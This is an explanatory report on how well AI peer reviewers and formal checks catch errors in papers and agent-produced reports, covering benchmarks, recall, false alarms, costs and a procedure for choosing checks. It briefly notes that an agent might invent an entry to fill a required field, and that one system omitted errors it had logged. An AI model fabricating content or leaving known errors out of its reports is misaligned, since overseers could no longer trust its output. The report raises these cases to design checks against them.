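Jayaram and colleagues' comparison with the original 21.1 per cent exaggerates the progress, because that figure covers every kind of error, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. o3 had found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, and their test measured only recall. When they offered the system to conference authors, 56 per cent of survey respondents at one conference and 65 per cent at another said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

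Other benchmarks use deliberately planted errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), models could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested whether a review mentioned the error among a paper's weaknesses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covered 74 papers in eight subject areas. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which also cites the best result from the 74-paper study.

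| Study | Errors | Recall of the best reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 natural, ten fields | 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural, equations and proofs | 90% |
| *FLAWS* | 713 seeded | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 seeded | 27% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | seeded in 74 papers | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 seeded | 71% |

These figures depend heavily on how hard the errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, so Litvak made a harder one. A recall of 71 per cent therefore partly reflects the difficulty the designer chose, and it is weak evidence of a reviewer's recall on an agent's real mistakes. Comparing a check and a reviewer on the same errors is more informative.

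Litvak's results also show that the models tend to miss the same errors. The best model found 71 errors, and all the general-purpose models together found 91. If the nine model runs in the results table had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about 1 in 2,000, but they missed 9 in 100. A formal check works differently, so it may add more than another model would.

Two of these studies suggest which errors such checks should target. The main failures in *ProReviewer* included overlooked numerical inconsistencies and errors that the system noted in its log but left out of its review. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system found were all omissions. One paper no longer stated that it reported every measure and exclusion. A schema with a required field for exclusions would reveal such an omission, although an agent might invent an entry to fill the field.

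### Giving a model reviewer tools for checking

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, come closest to the full experiment. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested twelve reviewers on these and on clean copies. The most blatant errors included percentages that add up to more than 100, which a simple sum would catch, and formulas with impossible dimensions, which a unit check would catch. Yet the ten more capable reviewers found, on average, only 72 per cent of the most blatant numerical errors in astrophysics and 59 per cent of the most blatant mathematical ones. Both groups also included other kinds of error.

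One comparison isolates the effect of tools. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed each paper in a single call, and again as an agent that could run Python, computer algebra and a library for checking units. On the astrophysics papers, the result depended on the instructions:

| Instructions | Numerical errors, single call | Numerical errors, with tools | Mathematical errors, single call | Mathematical errors, with tools |
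|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 56% | 42% | 33% | 19% |
| 471 words, naming the kinds of error | 87% | 89% | 52% | 71% |
| 5,946 words, with detailed procedures | 79% | 91% | 55% | 71% |

With only one sentence of instructions, the agent never wrote a script and did worse than the single call. With more guidance, tools raised the agent's recall for mathematical errors by 16 to 19 points. For numerical errors, most of the gain disappeared once the single call had the shorter list of what to look for. On the machine-learning papers, which have fewer equations, tools made no significant difference with the detailed instructions. The choice of model mattered more than tools did. With the short list and no tools, GPT-5.5 found 90 per cent of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers.

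The team's own system, Skepthical, always runs its checks. To check numbers, two models separately copy out statements that a program could test, and the system keeps those they agree on. A third model rereads each passage without being told the number, to catch misreadings. Python then applies one of eleven fixed tests, such as adding up a column. Finally, a model looks for numerical problems these tests can't find.

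Skepthical found 36 of the 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, and its numerical module reported 27 of them. It found 31 of the 42 mathematical errors, but the mathematics module reported only 7. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others. The modules missed numerical errors mainly because they never selected the relevant statement to check.

The study doesn't report how many of the 27 numerical errors the general reading also found, so the module may have added anywhere from none to all 27. The full experiment would measure that number. Claude also did this sorting in a single pass, without a second check.

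False alarms were rare overall, but mathematical flags were much less reliable than others. For the leading systems, the judges rejected 30 per cent of the mathematical flags on clean astrophysics papers and 67 per cent on machine-learning papers, compared with 3 per cent of flags about general issues. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, so the comparison on those flags may favour Skepthical.

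For code, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes one developer's experience. A model reviewed an application's design twice, the second time with data from a program showing how the application's files depended on one another. The data mostly confirmed what the model had already found. The second review also found a new problem, but the developer attributed this to repeating the review. In the same project, mechanical rules about which folders could import from which others caught several violations, which the agent corrected.

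### How often a flag is right

The reliability of a flag depends on how common errors are, as the dispute over statcheck showed. In the factory simulations, 30 of 237 finished models were wrong. The checks flagged 16 of these and 21 valid models, so 43 per cent of the flags were right.

Suppose the same checks run on 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 is wrong. They flag 53 of the 100 wrong models and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 53 of the 1,043 flags, or 5 per cent, are right. In general, if p is the share of results that are correct, r is the recall and f is the share of correct results that the check flags, the chance that a flag is right is (1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + pf). With the same recall and 1 result in 100 wrong, f must be no more than about 0.5 per cent for at least half of the flags to be right.

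A test on seeded errors can therefore be misleading. If half of the test items contain an error, 84 per cent of the flags from these checks will be right. The team should take r and f from the test, but p from its normal work.

It should also measure each check separately. One of the eight checks on the factory simulations made 15 of the 16 correct flags and no false alarms. If the team had run only that check, recall would have fallen from 53 to 50 per cent.

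Published rates also need careful reading, because studies use "false-positive rate" in two ways. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's 10 per cent is the share of correct models that were flagged. Zubeldia and colleagues' rate is the share of flags that were false.

### What checks and reviews cost

A model review is now cheap to run. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents per paper, or about 4 cents for each planted error it found. Gemini 3 Flash found half as many errors for less than half a cent per paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost about 50 dollars per paper and found fewer errors than GPT-5.5, though it found some that the other systems missed. Reviews can still take a while. Skepthical, for example, takes about 24 minutes to review a 12-page paper.

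Reading the reviews costs far more than generating them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. If a person paid 60 dollars an hour needs two minutes per comment, reading costs about 14 dollars per planted error found, more than 300 times the cost of running the model. Some of the other comments may have been about real flaws in the original papers, so the time spent reading them wasn't necessarily wasted.

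Adding reviewers produces many more comments for each extra error found. The other eight model runs in Litvak's table added 2,699 comments to GPT-5.5's, and the models together found 20 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone, or about 135 comments per extra error, including duplicates. A few well-chosen models would find most of the extra errors with fewer comments to read. Running the same model again may not help. When Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the repeats found nothing new, although four runs of o3 on SPOT found twice as many errors as one.

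For a formal check, the main costs are setting it up and dealing with its false alarms. Suppose it takes a day, at 480 dollars, to build a check for 10,000 results of which 100 are wrong. Review finds 60 of the 100 and the check finds 30, independently, so the check adds 12. If it takes five dollars of someone's time to dismiss each false alarm, the costs are:

| Correct results flagged | Building the check | Dismissing false alarms | Cost per extra error found |
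|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $0 | $40 |
| 1% | $480 | $495 | $81 |
| 10% | $480 | $4,950 | about $450 |

When a check raises few false alarms, most of the effort goes into building it, so the effort per result falls as the check covers more results. Extending the check doesn't help when there are many false alarms, because handling them takes most of the effort. In that case it is better to improve the labels or narrow the rule.

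### Choosing which checks to keep

Suppose an agent turns customer surveys into reports, and a model reviews each report. A team could choose its checks as follows:

1. **List the likely errors.** Start with mistakes that customers or colleagues have already reported, and add others that would do serious harm.
2. **Find the rule that each error would break.** If no rule fits, leave that error to review.
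3. **Plant about 30 errors of each kind in correct reports.** Vary how obvious they are, and include any real mistakes from the past. Someone other than the author of the checks should do this, so that the errors don't simply match the rules.
4. **Run the checks and the reviewer separately.** Count what only the checks find, and run both on unaltered reports to count false alarms.
5. **Work out the cost per extra error,** using the error rate in ordinary reports.

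The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Planted error | Check | Found by the check | Found by review | Found only by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong percentage | Recalculate it from the answers | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Quotation that no customer wrote | Search the stored answers | 29 | 2 | 27 |
| Group sizes that don't match the total | Add them up | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Conclusion that the figures don't support | None | – | 19 | – |

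The first two checks are worth keeping. The third adds nothing to what the reviewer finds, but it may still be useful if it never raises false alarms, because the agent can then fix the mistake before the review. If it does raise them, the team should drop it. Catching unsupported conclusions requires a reviewer, and this one missed 11 of the 30, so the team might have a different model or a person review that part of the report.

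The team then has to decide what happens when a report fails a check:

- **Block it** if the flag is almost certainly right and the harm would be hard to undo. A report with an invented quotation shouldn't reach a customer.
- **Return it to the agent** if the message contains enough information to fix the mistake, as with a wrong percentage. Limit the number of attempts and keep the first version.
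- **Send it to a person** if flags are often false, or if the source documents may contradict each other. When two spreadsheets give different totals, the agent can't settle the matter by editing the report.

The team should repeat the test when it changes the agent or the reviewer. A new agent may make different mistakes, and a better reviewer may find errors that previously only the checks caught.
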